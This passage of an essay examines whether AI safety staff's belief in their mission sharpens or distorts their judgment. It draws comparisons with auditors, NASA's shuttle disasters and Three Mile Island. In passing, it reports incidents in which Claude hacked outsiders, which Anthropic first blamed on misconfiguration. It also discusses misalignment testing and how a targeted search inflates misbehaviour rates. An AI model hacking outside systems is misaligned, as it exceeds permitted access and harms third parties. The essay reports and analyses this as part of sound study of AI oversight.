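Anthropic has hired accordingly. It had a safety team before it had a product, and most of its early employees came from the AI safety community, according to Nolan. It uses its interview question about the stock going to zero to find people who would accept that loss. Amodei apparently doubts that the screening still works. Landymore (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO Says His Employees Are a Bunch of Untrustworthy Rats* that Amodei was concerned new hires were not there for the mission. If conviction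 does protect judgment, rapid growth is itself a safety problem, because it can bring in people who lack that conviction.

There is some evidence that rivals have followed Anthropic's example. Anthropic published the first safety framework in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own within a year. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), by a pseudonymous critic of the company, accepts that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. But governments were pushing too. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that the twelve companies it compares published their frameworks following the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, so Anthropic's example can't be the only cause.

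More recent evidence is discouraging. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) has a panel of seven experts grade companies on their safety practices. Eight companies have grades from both of the last two editions:

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− |
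| xAI | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F |

Anthropic has the highest grade, which fits the view that its mission makes it more careful. But only one of its seven rivals improved, and four got worse. These results make it hard to argue that the race to the top is succeeding at the moment. They don't prove that it has failed, because the panel may have become stricter as models grew more capable, and the institute added two measures of current harms.

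Rivals can also copy a company that weakens its safety commitments. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, and some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. If a leader raises standards across the industry by example, it will probably also lower them when it weakens its own.

### Two employees' accounts

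Some people have joined Anthropic despite serious doubts about AI companies. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had spent almost seven years at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, joined in November 2025 to help write the document describing Claude's intended character. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), he put the chance that AI will destroy humanity's future in the double digits. He thought that no company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone.

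He joined because he thought he might do more good inside. Frontier companies can show how to test for danger, credibly share evidence of it and support regulation, and he judged Anthropic unusually likely to do these things. He felt worse about the AI industry when he imagined it without Anthropic. He was less sure than he wanted to be that the company was good for the world, but he did not think his decision depended on that, as long as his own work there did good.

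Carlsmith also expected the job to put pressure on his judgment. People absorb the views of those around them, he wrote, and an AI company may be an echo chamber. He planned to keep talking to people who disagreed with the company, and to make sure he could comfortably afford to leave. He negotiated the right to publish without the company's approval on anything except his work there, and said he would treat losing the ability to write publicly as a strong reason to quit. He accepted equity for the time being and acknowledged the conflict of interest. In the comments on the post, another Anthropic employee said that equity had very little effect on their own decisions, and that social environment and the status of the job were much larger sources of bias.

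Carlsmith's post is good evidence that people can work at Anthropic without playing down the danger. It is weaker evidence that they will act on their fears when a release is at stake, because he wrote it before he started. The post may have more lasting value as a baseline, since few employees have set down their views in such detail before joining. Anyone can compare it with what Carlsmith says after several years at the company.

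Calvin French-Owen is less worried in *Reflections on OpenAI* (2025), a memoir of his roughly one year at the company, where he helped launch its coding agent, Codex. He found that safety was a bigger part of the company than online criticism would suggest, and that many people worked on it. Most of them dealt with practical risks such as hate speech, self-harm, political manipulation and help with biological weapons. Fewer worked on the possibility of AI systems seeking power, and the company did not publish most of its safety work.

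French-Owen thought everyone he met was trying to do the right thing. He was an engineer on a team that built and launched Codex in seven weeks, so he saw safety work mainly as someone waiting to ship. His account shows that outsiders can underestimate how much safety work a company does, but it doesn't establish whether that work ever changed a decision.

A shared mission may also affect which dangers people notice. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, thinks Anthropic has always concentrated too much on future catastrophes and too little on the harm its products can do now. The AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* includes her comments and examples of criminals using Claude to commit fraud and steal Mexican government data. If Khlaaf is right, a company can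 be sincerely vigilant about one kind of risk and still neglect another.

### Amodei's reply to Calvin

In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, published a list of nine things Anthropic had done in the past year that seemed to conflict with its mission. Amodei answered at length. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the exchange.

Amodei said that much of what Calvin criticized followed from the race to the top, which works far better when the careful company is at the frontier. He then gave his own list of choices that had helped safety but hurt Anthropic. The company had backed California's law on safety frameworks when regulation was unpopular, and had argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. It had put strict biological safeguards on its models and delayed Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It had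 refused to sell to companies based in China, supported limits on chip exports, and clashed with the Pentagon over how the military could use Claude. Amodei also mentioned the company's detailed safety reports and its recent gift of 5 percent of its stock to a public benefit fund.

Economists call actions like these costly signals. Any company can say it cares about safety, but one that was only pretending would be less willing to make sacrifices for it. Amodei's list makes it hard to believe that the mission is purely for show. Mowshowitz agreed that the costs were substantial, though he thought other legitimate considerations had compelled Anthropic to act in several cases.

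Supporting a law or giving away stock can be a real sacrifice, but it is weak evidence of how carefully staff interpret an alarming test result. The Mythos delay and the biological safeguards are better evidence, because in both cases people at Anthropic saw a danger in their own product and gave up revenue to reduce it. But the danger in these cases was fairly concrete. Staff had worrying results from biological trials and had blocked what looked like attempts to misuse the models for weapons. Belief in the mission may protect judgment less when the evidence is less clear, as it is for misalignment.

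Calvin's list included an example of this. Anthropic wrote to Congress that incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals. It later walked the letter back. Calvin also cited a remark by the company that "you can't do safety from second place", and a draft federal bill that would have overridden significant parts of state AI law. Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled all three better. He described four other items, including huge computing deals and heavy spending on automated AI research, as ordinary business that predated his call for the industry to slow down. He defended the remaining two as necessary for flexibility: the decision to drop unilateral commitments to pause, and a weaker compliance framework with no binding rules on how the company uses models internally.

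Both men chose their own examples, so counting them will not show whether Anthropic's conviction usually wins. The letter deserves more weight than most of the other examples because it was a lenient safety judgment that Anthropic itself retreated from. The workforce's commitment did not prevent the company from sending the letter, although it may have helped get it corrected.

### The November 2026 statement and Soares

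The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement* (2026) on November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. Its signatories declare that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company" and accuse it of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. They also say that Anthropic uses its reputation for safety to attract investors and employees while weakening its pledges and lobbying for regulation that suits it. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, warned of a company that "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". His warning is close to Zarkesh's complaint, though Hendrycks has not worked at Anthropic.

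The signatories include AI safety researchers, people who want AI built as fast as possible, novelists and three Fields medalists. This range shows that distrust of Anthropic is widespread, but it adds little evidence about the company's judgment, because few signatories have seen its internal decisions. Some signatories also had ties to a favorable rating of Anthropic. David Krueger, an AI researcher, served on the panel that gave it the top grade in July, and the Future of Life Institute, whose president and chair also signed, published that grade. Signing was consistent with the rating, because the top grade was a C+, which can be better than every rival's and still fall far short of what the technology requires.

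Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, had already answered part of the charge about lobbying. He said the draft bill put ideas the company had long advocated into legislative language for a few congressional offices, and left out some things the company would like to see in law. Mowshowitz replied in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026) that a bill a company circulates is effectively what it is asking for.

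Nate Soares, who also signed, makes a more precise argument in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (Soares, 2026). He is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligent AI could kill everyone. Soares takes Anthropic's leaders at their word that the danger is serious and that they can't stop the race, only run it more safely. Though he doesn't know whether building the technology on those grounds is moral, he is sure that anyone who does so takes on a greater duty to do everything they can to change the circumstances that make it seem necessary. He thinks Anthropic has failed in this duty.

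Soares gives the example of a television interview in September 2026, in which Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. According to Soares, Amodei changed the subject, and came closest to answering when he called the chance that things go wrong "not all that high". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, had been much blunter that month in a post that Newport quotes in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. Hubinger wrote that staff really do believe it, and put the chance above 10 percent within a decade. Amodei may have become more optimistic since he wrote his 2022 memo to staff, or he may have softened his answer for a television audience.

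Amodei can point to his policy proposals as an effort to change the circumstances. In June he called for mandatory testing of advanced models and government power to block dangerous ones, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Soares and Amodei therefore disagree mainly about how much a company with these beliefs must do. Soares's argument is still a problem for the view that conviction guarantees careful conduct, because the leaders he criticizes already seem to have the conviction.

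Mowshowitz suggests that the disagreement depends on how hard it is to make AI safe. He thinks Anthropic could do it, after fixing some failings, if it mainly takes people who care and who run their operations well. But if the technical problems are much harder than that, he considers the outlook grim for everyone, however committed the staff are.

### What the companies have written down

The Navy told aircraft carrier crews who could stop a landing, and officers backed those who did, so crews did not have to rely on good intentions. AI companies' safety frameworks show how far the companies have made similar arrangements, at least in writing.

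Stelling and colleagues, at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored twelve companies' frameworks in December 2025 against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. The governance score, which covers risk culture, decision-making, internal challenge, audit, board oversight and transparency, had a median of 20 percent. A framework that combined the best governance practices already in use at the companies would have scored 75 percent, so the newness of the technology doesn't fully explain the low scores.

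The companies' frameworks compare poorly with the habits Weick and Sutcliffe described. People who worry constantly about failure look for dangers nobody has listed, but most companies scored near zero on commitments to identify unknown risks. On an aircraft carrier, everyone knows who can stop a landing, but many of the frameworks don't make clear who makes the final decision or has a veto. Only Anthropic described an executive risk officer in detail, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

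A framework records what a company has promised, but staff may be more or less careful than it requires. Anthropic ranked first, which fits the view that a safety mission leads a company to build better safeguards. But it scored barely a third of the available points, which leaves much to the judgment of the people in charge.

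## The view that money, rivalry and routine matter more than belief

The people who decide whether a model is safe enough often own shares in the company, face launch dates and follow set procedures. Researchers who study corporate scandals and industrial accidents tend to trace bad judgment to conditions like these. If they are right, someone who didn't care about the mission would make much the same decisions in the same job.

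Proponents of this view offer two main explanations. One is that people come to believe what suits whoever pays them, even when they try to be fair. The other is that organizations get used to warning signs when nothing goes wrong, even if everyone follows the rules.

### Why honest accountants approve bad accounts

US law requires companies with publicly traded shares to have an outside auditor check their accounts. But the company hires and pays the auditor, and can fire it. *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, identifies this arrangement as a threat to impartiality. Audits failed badly in a series of scandals around 2000, including three at companies audited by Arthur Andersen. Waste Management had overstated its earnings by $1.43 billion over five years, Enron cut its previously reported profits by $650 million, and WorldCom cut its own by $9 billion.

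In *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002), Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore argued that unconscious bias was a bigger problem than the crooked accountants many people blamed. Accounting rules leave room for judgment, and an auditor who wants to keep a client tends to accept evidence in the client's favor and look for faults in the rest. According to a summary by Martin, the article cites research showing that very little ambiguity is enough to bias a judgment, and that people can't remove the bias even when they try. In *The Challenge of Auditor Independence*, Bazerman and Loewenstein therefore urged the US Securities and Exchange Commission to remove the conflict of interest itself instead of pursuing better training or stronger sanctions.

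Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, use the term "moral seduction" for a process in which pressures build up so gradually that an auditor may never face an obvious choice between honesty and the client. Most professionals think their own decisions are justified and that critics exaggerate the problem, so an auditor's sincere assurance of independence is weak evidence that the auditor is independent.

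Arthur Andersen's history is a warning to companies that rely on their founding values. Moore and Loewenstein (2004) recount that the firm's founder once refused to bend the rules for a client "for all the money in the city of Chicago". The firm was proud of its reputation for integrity for decades, but later partners still approved Enron's accounts.

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested the theory on 139 professional auditors. Each read five short cases that depended on points the accounting rules left unclear. Half were asked to imagine that the company had hired them, and half that they were working for an outside investor. The first group approved the company's accounts 29 percent of the time, and the second group 21 percent. If the role made no difference, a gap this large would appear by chance only about 4 times in 100.

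These auditors had good reason to be careful, because they had recently come from Arthur Andersen and had signed a consent form titled "Auditor independence and bias". Experience made no difference to the results. But the cases were hypothetical and nobody earned more by approving the accounts, so the experiment shows the effect of taking a side more clearly than the effect of money.

### Shares, launch dates and rivals

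AI companies' own testers are less independent than auditors, because they work for, and often partly own, the company whose product they assess. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reported that some researchers wanted shares in Anthropic or OpenAI before the companies went public. Some also thought they had limited time to earn high pay for their skills, because AI might eventually automate more of their work. Once a company's shares trade publicly, employees who own them can see how a delay or an alarming test result affects their savings.

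Amodei's reported worry that new hires come for the money rests on one unnamed source in the same article. The Next Web's *Anthropic pays AI's biggest salaries* relays the objection that Anthropic itself pays the most in the industry. Two former employees told Axios that the interview question about the stock going to zero was not part of the process in their time, and posts by applicants suggest that Anthropic was using it by 2025. The company may have added the question because it had begun to worry that people were joining for the money.

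There is also evidence that money is not the only influence on where employees choose to work. Burleigh (2025) reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says his employees are refusing Zuckerberg’s $100 million* that many staff had turned down offers from Meta, and that Anthropic kept its employees better than Meta, OpenAI or Google DeepMind did. Those who stayed may have cared about the mission, or may have expected their Anthropic shares to be worth more. Their pay and their decision to stay do not show how they interpret a test result.

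Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in May 2024 is more relevant. Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, led its Superalignment team, which was trying to find ways to control AI systems smarter than people before anyone built one. OpenAI had promised the team 20 percent of its computing power. *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* (Salib, 2024) reports that both men left in the same week and the company disbanded the team. Leike wrote that his team had struggled to get enough computing power for crucial research, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

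Leike's complaint was about OpenAI's priorities. He didn't say that belief in the mission had made his colleagues complacent, and he soon joined Anthropic, according to Fortune (2025), so he evidently thought a different company could do better. His account is less clear about why OpenAI favored products over safety. Executives could have done so because they sincerely thought that staying ahead was the safest course.

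OpenAI's launch of GPT-4o that same month is the best-documented case of a deadline putting pressure on a safety judgment. In a July 2024 investigation that the Sun Journal reprinted, the Washington Post reported that leaders had set the launch date and invited staff to a party before testing began. Testers fit the evaluations for catastrophic risk into a week, despite complaints from employees. A member of the preparedness team said a week had been enough but conceded that the timing was "squeezed". An OpenAI spokesperson denied that the company had cut corners.

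The team had prepared for the short window by rehearsing the tests, lining up human evaluators in several cities, and agreeing with leaders to launch an earlier version, which it had already tested, if a result was alarming. This plan gave leaders a fairly easy way to act on bad news, but no alarming result came, so they never had to use it. Staff had expected the model to pass, and the Post did not report that the conclusion was wrong. Still, the schedule left little time for anyone to investigate a surprise.

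OpenAI promised to allow more time for testing in future. It has since revised its framework and reportedly dissolved the preparedness team, but neither change guarantees that testers get enough time. Anthropic's staff were also short of time when they assessed Opus 4.6 in early 2026.

Money and deadlines can distort judgment at companies with no grand mission. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) give the example of Boeing in *Unsafe at any AUC*. Under business pressure, Boeing suppressed many safety activities around a new subsystem on its 737 MAX 8. The company told regulators that the subsystem's good performance on a military tanker was enough evidence. But the subsystem worked differently on the airliner in ways Boeing did not explain to pilots, and fatal crashes followed.

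The incentive argument and Zarkesh's lead to different predictions about what a company does when its rival is just as careful. If the company cares only about total risk, it should accept any delay that makes its system safer, because losing the lead to that rival doesn't increase the risk. A company worried about sales would still hurry. If the incentive argument is right, judgments should also become more lenient before a stock market listing or a big launch, and employees with a lot of stock should be more lenient than equally devoted colleagues with little.

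Competition alone does not easily explain why the companies differ so much. Anthropic, Meta and xAI compete for some of the same staff and customers, but their latest grades from the Future of Life Institute ranged from C+ to F. Part of that gap may still be commercial, if Anthropic's customers pay for its reputation for being careful. Axios points out that the company's apparent sacrifices may not have reduced its overall revenue, since its Claude app topped the US download charts after the company's dispute with the Pentagon.

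### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

The argument about routine comes largely from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard. The shuttle's booster rockets were built in segments, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint against hot gas. The launch morning was cold, and the seals in one joint failed.

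The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the problem to 1977, when a test showed that the joints opened slightly under pressure instead of closing as the designers had expected. Leon Ray, a NASA engineer, called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable", but Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, didn't think the gap would cause serious trouble. In 1980 NASA listed the second ring as a backup for the first, but noted in the same entry that it might not seal if the first one failed late.

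On the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, hot gas burned 0.053 inches into one of the first rings. The designers had not expected gas to touch the rings. Thiokol blamed holes in the protective putty and began testing ways to apply it better. In December 1982 NASA accepted that the joint had no reliable backup, classified it as a more serious risk and kept flying. In 1985 gas got past a first ring and damaged the second. NASA formally restricted launches, but managers waived the restriction for the flights that followed.

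*The Challenger Launch Decision* (Vaughan, 2015), first published in 1996, describes a cycle that NASA repeated for years. Engineers noticed a sign of danger, officially recorded it, reviewed the evidence and decided that the risk was acceptable. The shuttle then flew. When it came back safely, the damage they had accepted became the standard for judging the next flight. Each decision moved the limit a little, and NASA did not notice how far it had moved since 1977. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance.

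Vaughan explains in *System Effects* that each decision seemed reasonable at the time. Some signals were mixed, because a flight with little or no damage often followed one with damage, so engineers concluded they had fixed the problem. Other signals were weak, because the damage seemed to come from unusual circumstances. Eventually damage became so common that engineers took it as a sign that the boosters were working as predicted.

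NASA's procedures reinforced these conclusions. Every flight first went through a four-level review, and anyone could argue against launching. But senior reviewers depended on the project engineers for data and analysis, so the same reasoning went up from one level to the next. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy, because the organization's structure hid how serious the problem was even though nobody concealed it. Staff who had followed all the rules were convinced they had done everything possible to make the flight safe.

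Vaughan began the research expecting to find misconduct. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, the commission's report made NASA's managers seem to have knowingly gambled, but the original documents convinced Vaughan that they had followed a consistent process. Schedule pressure affected them, but they still halted flights for problems they recognized as deadly, such as a cracked fuel duct. Vaughan's explanation doesn't require any special enthusiasm for spaceflight, since bored engineers who applied the same rules to the same data could have made the same mistake.

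Some of the commission's findings fit this account less well. NASA played down the joint problem in management briefings and left the 1981 damage out of its top-level review for the next flight. Before Challenger's last launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying below 53°F. Their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA, and the shuttle took off at 36°F. Years of routine help explain why the managers weren't more alarmed, but they overruled the engineers deliberately. The commission also described a "can-do" attitude that drew resources away from safety work. Vaughan treats this attitude as part of NASA's culture, so even this account gives enthusiasm some role.

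The argument gained support in 2003, when the shuttle Columbia broke apart on its return because a piece of foam had damaged its wing. NASA had got used to foam strikes much as it had got used to damaged O-rings, although the managers responsible for the Challenger decision had moved or retired long before. If routine is the main cause, new people will repeat the mistake as long as the procedures and pressures stay the same, whereas replacing the managers should have helped more if belief is the main cause, unless their successors believed just as strongly.

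AI companies could drift in the same way. In its biological trial of Opus 4.6, Anthropic compared people who used the model with people who had used its predecessor. Such comparisons are useful, but they can hide a slow change. If each model gave 10 percent more help than the last and staff accepted each increase, the help would be 2.6 times its original level after ten increases. A threshold prevents this only if it stays fixed. Anthropic has rewritten thresholds and, like several rivals, weakened its pledges to pause.

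Anthropic at first blamed the circumstances of the tests for Claude's hacking of outsiders, which also resembles NASA's treatment of weak signals. The company later backed away from that explanation and raised its estimate of misalignment risk, which is the opposite of normalization. But NASA also gave the joint a more serious classification in 1982 and kept flying, so Anthropic's higher estimate makes a difference only if the company also changes what it does.

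### Three Mile Island and accidents by design

The nuclear industry developed a similar confidence from its good record. On March 28, 1979, a fairly minor equipment failure at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania became the worst accident in commercial nuclear power up to that time, after operators mistakenly cut back the emergency cooling. The mathematician John Kemeny led the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island. Its report, *The Need For Change* (1979), concluded that many years without evidence of harm to the public had turned a belief that plants were safe enough into "a conviction".

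This conviction affected what people prepared for. Engineers had studied dramatic failures, such as a break in a large cooling pipe, and assumed that smaller ones needed less attention. Regulators and companies came to equate following the rules with being safe. Thirteen months before the accident, an engineer at the company that supplied the reactor's steam system warned that operators elsewhere had wrongly turned off emergency cooling. He asked for clear instructions to operators, but none were issued.

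The Kemeny Commission did blame a belief, but one that came from experience and didn't require a sense of mission. If the same applies to AI companies, staff would become more lenient with every uneventful release, including those who joined only for the pay.

A clean safety record is often weaker evidence than it seems. The space shuttle flew 24 times without losing a crew before the Challenger disaster. If each flight had carried a 4 percent risk of disaster, the program would have had a 38 percent chance of completing 24 flights without one. At a 10 percent risk, the chance would have been 8 percent. AI companies also have a short record, and each new model can do things that earlier ones could not.

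Charles Perrow, whose theory Sagan tested on the nuclear arsenal, drew a more pessimistic lesson from Three Mile Island than Kemeny's commissioners, who wanted the industry to change its attitudes. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that systems whose parts interact in unforeseeable ways will eventually fail badly however careful their operators are, and he thought better attitudes could not remove this kind of danger.

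If Perrow is right, a careful company and a careless one that run similar systems will have this kind of accident at similar rates. His claim doesn't cover disasters like Challenger, which he did not count as a normal accident because NASA had known about the faulty joint for years. His argument is also about why accidents happen, so it explains a bad safety judgment only where people have overlooked how the parts of a system might combine.

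Kroll and colleagues think AI developers often make that mistake by concentrating on testing and improving the model, when much of the danger comes from how it interacts with people, other software and business incentives. They also criticize developers for multiplying the failure rates of separate parts and being reassured by the tiny result. If three safeguards each fail one time in ten, and the failures are independent, all three fail together one time in a thousand. But if there is also a 2 percent chance that a single cause disables all of them, the risk is about 2.1 percent, roughly 21 times as high. An enthusiast and a skeptic who both used this faulty method would underestimate the danger equally.

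### Misjudgment without money

Moore and colleagues ran two further experiments that separate the effect of money from that of taking sides. In one, 112 volunteers worked in groups of four, as a buyer, a seller and an adviser to each, to negotiate the sale of a company. After advising their clients, the advisers privately gave the experimenters an estimate of the company's value. They earned a bonus if they came within $3 million of the value set by eight professors of accounting and finance. The professors' value was $14 million, while the sellers' advisers gave an average of $17.6 million and the buyers' advisers $9.8 million.

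The researchers paid some advisers a flat $9, some according to the sale price, and some partly through future business that the client could award. The method of payment had no significant effect on the private estimates. Advisers on the flat fee were still biased, even though they had nothing to gain by favoring their client and would have earned more by being accurate. Advisers were also poor judges of their own bias. Buyers' advisers thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $130,000 on average, but their estimates were $4.2 million below the professors'.

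In the other experiment, every adviser received the flat fee, and the researchers varied how well the advisers knew their clients. The gap appeared again, at $16.5 million against $11.3 million. Getting to know the client made no clear difference, and even advisers who never met their clients favored them somewhat.

Money alone does not explain these results well. Neither does routine, because the volunteers had no history of safe outcomes and no established procedures to trust. A mission does not explain them either, since nobody thought the sale served a larger cause. Working for one side seems to have been enough to bias them. If that is true at AI companies, taking away employees' shares would not make them impartial as long as they worked for people who wanted the launch.

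The experiments don't show that money is harmless. Each combination of role and payment had only about nine advisers, so the researchers could have missed anything but a large effect, and a few dollars are a poor substitute for a fortune in stock. Payment did affect what the advisers told their clients. Only 17 percent of those hoping for future business endorsed the client's valuation unchanged, compared with about half of the others. Most of the changes suggested by those hoping for future business pushed the valuation further in the client's favor. At an AI company, money might therefore influence the published wording of a risk assessment more than it influences what the writers privately think.

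### How a mission can make money respectable

People who blame belief have a good reply to the incentive argument. Few employees like to think they approved a risky product to get rich. A mission narrative lets them think instead that they approved it because revenue pays for safety research and keeps the careful company ahead. They may still want the launch for the money, but the mission lets them feel good about it.

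Moral seduction works in a similar way. Accounting firms that earned consulting fees from the companies they audited argued that consulting helped them understand their clients' accounts. The argument was plausible and may sometimes have been true, which made the conflict of interest easier to accept. A mission may make an incentive more respectable than an ordinary excuse would, but the accountants needed only professional pride, so people can evidently find a respectable reason without a mission.

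Moore and colleagues suggest that people who take a side for money know why they did so, and can go on privately disagreeing. People under social or moral pressure have no such easy explanation for what they have said, so they may change their beliefs to match it. By this reasoning, a mission could lead employees to sincerely believe that the product is safe, when they would otherwise have recognized the influence of their pay. The researchers proposed the idea to explain why pay had so little effect in their experiment, and did not test it directly.

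Charitable pledges offer a way to test this view at AI companies. Amodei has repeatedly promised to give away 80 percent of his wealth, according to Axios, and his co-founders have made large pledges too. If personal gain makes people lenient about safety, employees who have pledged most of their stock should be stricter than colleagues with similar holdings who plan to keep theirs. But if the mission makes earning the money seem respectable, a pledge may not make employees stricter, because a higher share price would also mean more money for good causes.

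## The view that a safety mission exaggerates danger

Some critics in government, industry and academia think that companies like Anthropic make AI look more dangerous than it is. Some of them believe the companies use fear to win customers and favorable laws, while others believe that staff have frightened themselves. The distinction matters because an executive who exaggerates on purpose still knows the real estimate and can use it inside the company, while one who sincerely overestimates the danger doesn't have that estimate to use.

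### Regulatory capture

The best-known accusation comes from David Sacks, a technology investor who was President Trump's AI czar and now co-chairs the president's science and technology council. In October 2025 he wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes regulation to benefit itself. Sacks argues that Anthropic frightens officials into requiring tests and permits that it can afford but startups can't.

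Sacks has repeated the charge as Anthropic's proposals have grown. In August 2026 he compared a federal AI regulator to the offices that license American drivers, calling it a "DMV for AI" that would leave models in long queues while China pressed ahead. In September he told CBS News that "this is becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). He prefers product liability, which lets people sue over harm, to an approval system, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026).

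Sacks's latest complaint is about a plan that Dario Amodei published on November 30, which includes mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and government power to block training or releases. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, quote Sacks as replying that these are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb". He has a point about fixed costs, which take up a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. Compliance costs of $50 million a year would be less than 0.1 percent of the $65 billion in annual revenue that Anthropic was on course for in August, but half the revenue of a startup that earned $100 million.

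Amodei answers that regulation need not burden the startup. He said in August that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow frontier companies and help smaller competitors (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*). Many of the rules Anthropic has supported exempt companies with low revenue or low spending on training, or apply only to the most advanced models. Whether the accusation holds therefore depends heavily on the details of each bill.

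Amodei's November plan would also make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. That wait would burden Anthropic far more than paperwork would. But if every company had to wait at the same stage, rivals would later lose the same amount of time, so the leader would keep most of its lead.

The charge of self-interest is more convincing for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. OpenAI and Anthropic, which keep their main models closed, have warned policymakers about these models, and Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) points out that closed-model companies stand to benefit from the extra scrutiny. Some supporters of regulation are also suspicious of the companies. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, wants government to regulate AI but not to leave the solution to Anthropic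 and OpenAI.

Still, a rule can benefit a company and also be necessary. The economist Bruce Yandle made this point in 1983 using laws against Sunday alcohol sales, which Baptists supported on principle and bootleggers for profit. At an AI company, the same person can have both motives. Sacks has interests too. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) noted that he and others on the White House AI team came from wealthy parts of Silicon Valley.

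Sacks has sometimes suggested a more sincere motive. *David Sacks Calls Out Anthropic's Regulatory Plot* (2026), from the conservative advocacy site MRC Free Speech America, reports that he said in March 2026 that ideology, rather than a wish to shut out competitors, might have driven Anthropic. Albergotti (2025) also judged that Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark were not faking their concern, in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*. Amodei's private estimate in 2022 was gloomier than his recent television answer, which is hard to explain if his fear is only for show.

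### Sincere but mistaken alarm

Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, who now has his own company, AMI Labs, thinks the fear is sincere but unreasonable. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), he said that staff who belong to effective altruism, a movement that has long worried about AI wiping out humanity, suffer from "paranoia" that leads them to make poor decisions. He called Amodei "completely deluded". LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honor, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on the technology behind modern AI. Hinton and Bengio are deeply concerned about its risks, so expertise alone doesn't settle whether the fear is reasonable.

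Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more careful argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without becoming anything like a separate species. They object to both utopian and dystopian forecasts that treat AI as a highly autonomous superintelligence.

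In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect rapid progress and call advanced AI transformative, but they still expect the speed of human and organizational change to limit its effects. For example, AI may find a drug quickly, but the drug must then go through clinical trials. They think such bottlenecks are ignored by many AI chief executives and by some of the industry's strongest critics, who concentrate on slowing AI development. They would put much more effort into making society resilient.

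If these critics are right, safety staff may be correct about what a model can do but overestimate how directly that ability leads to catastrophe. This seems more plausible for some dangers than for others. AI can't transform a hospital until the hospital decides to change, but an attacker who uses AI to find a flaw in the hospital's software can exploit it without the hospital's cooperation.

Kapoor and colleagues also doubt that AI can yet do open-ended research, the ability that many forecasts of explosive progress rely on. They report that expert reviewers rejected papers written by frontier agents, and they think AI is improving much faster on tasks whose answers are easy to check. But AI can speed up a company's researchers even if it can't write a good paper on its own, so the rejections don't conflict with METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed.

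### How a search for danger can mislead

Companies hire many safety researchers who already worry about AI and ask them to look for dangerous behavior, so the researchers design tests for the things they fear. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 percent of the situations a team could invent. If the team tries 200 at random, it has an 87 percent chance of finding at least one where the model misbehaves. It can then refine that situation until the model misbehaves almost every time. The high rate it reports will be accurate for that test but a poor guide to how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use.

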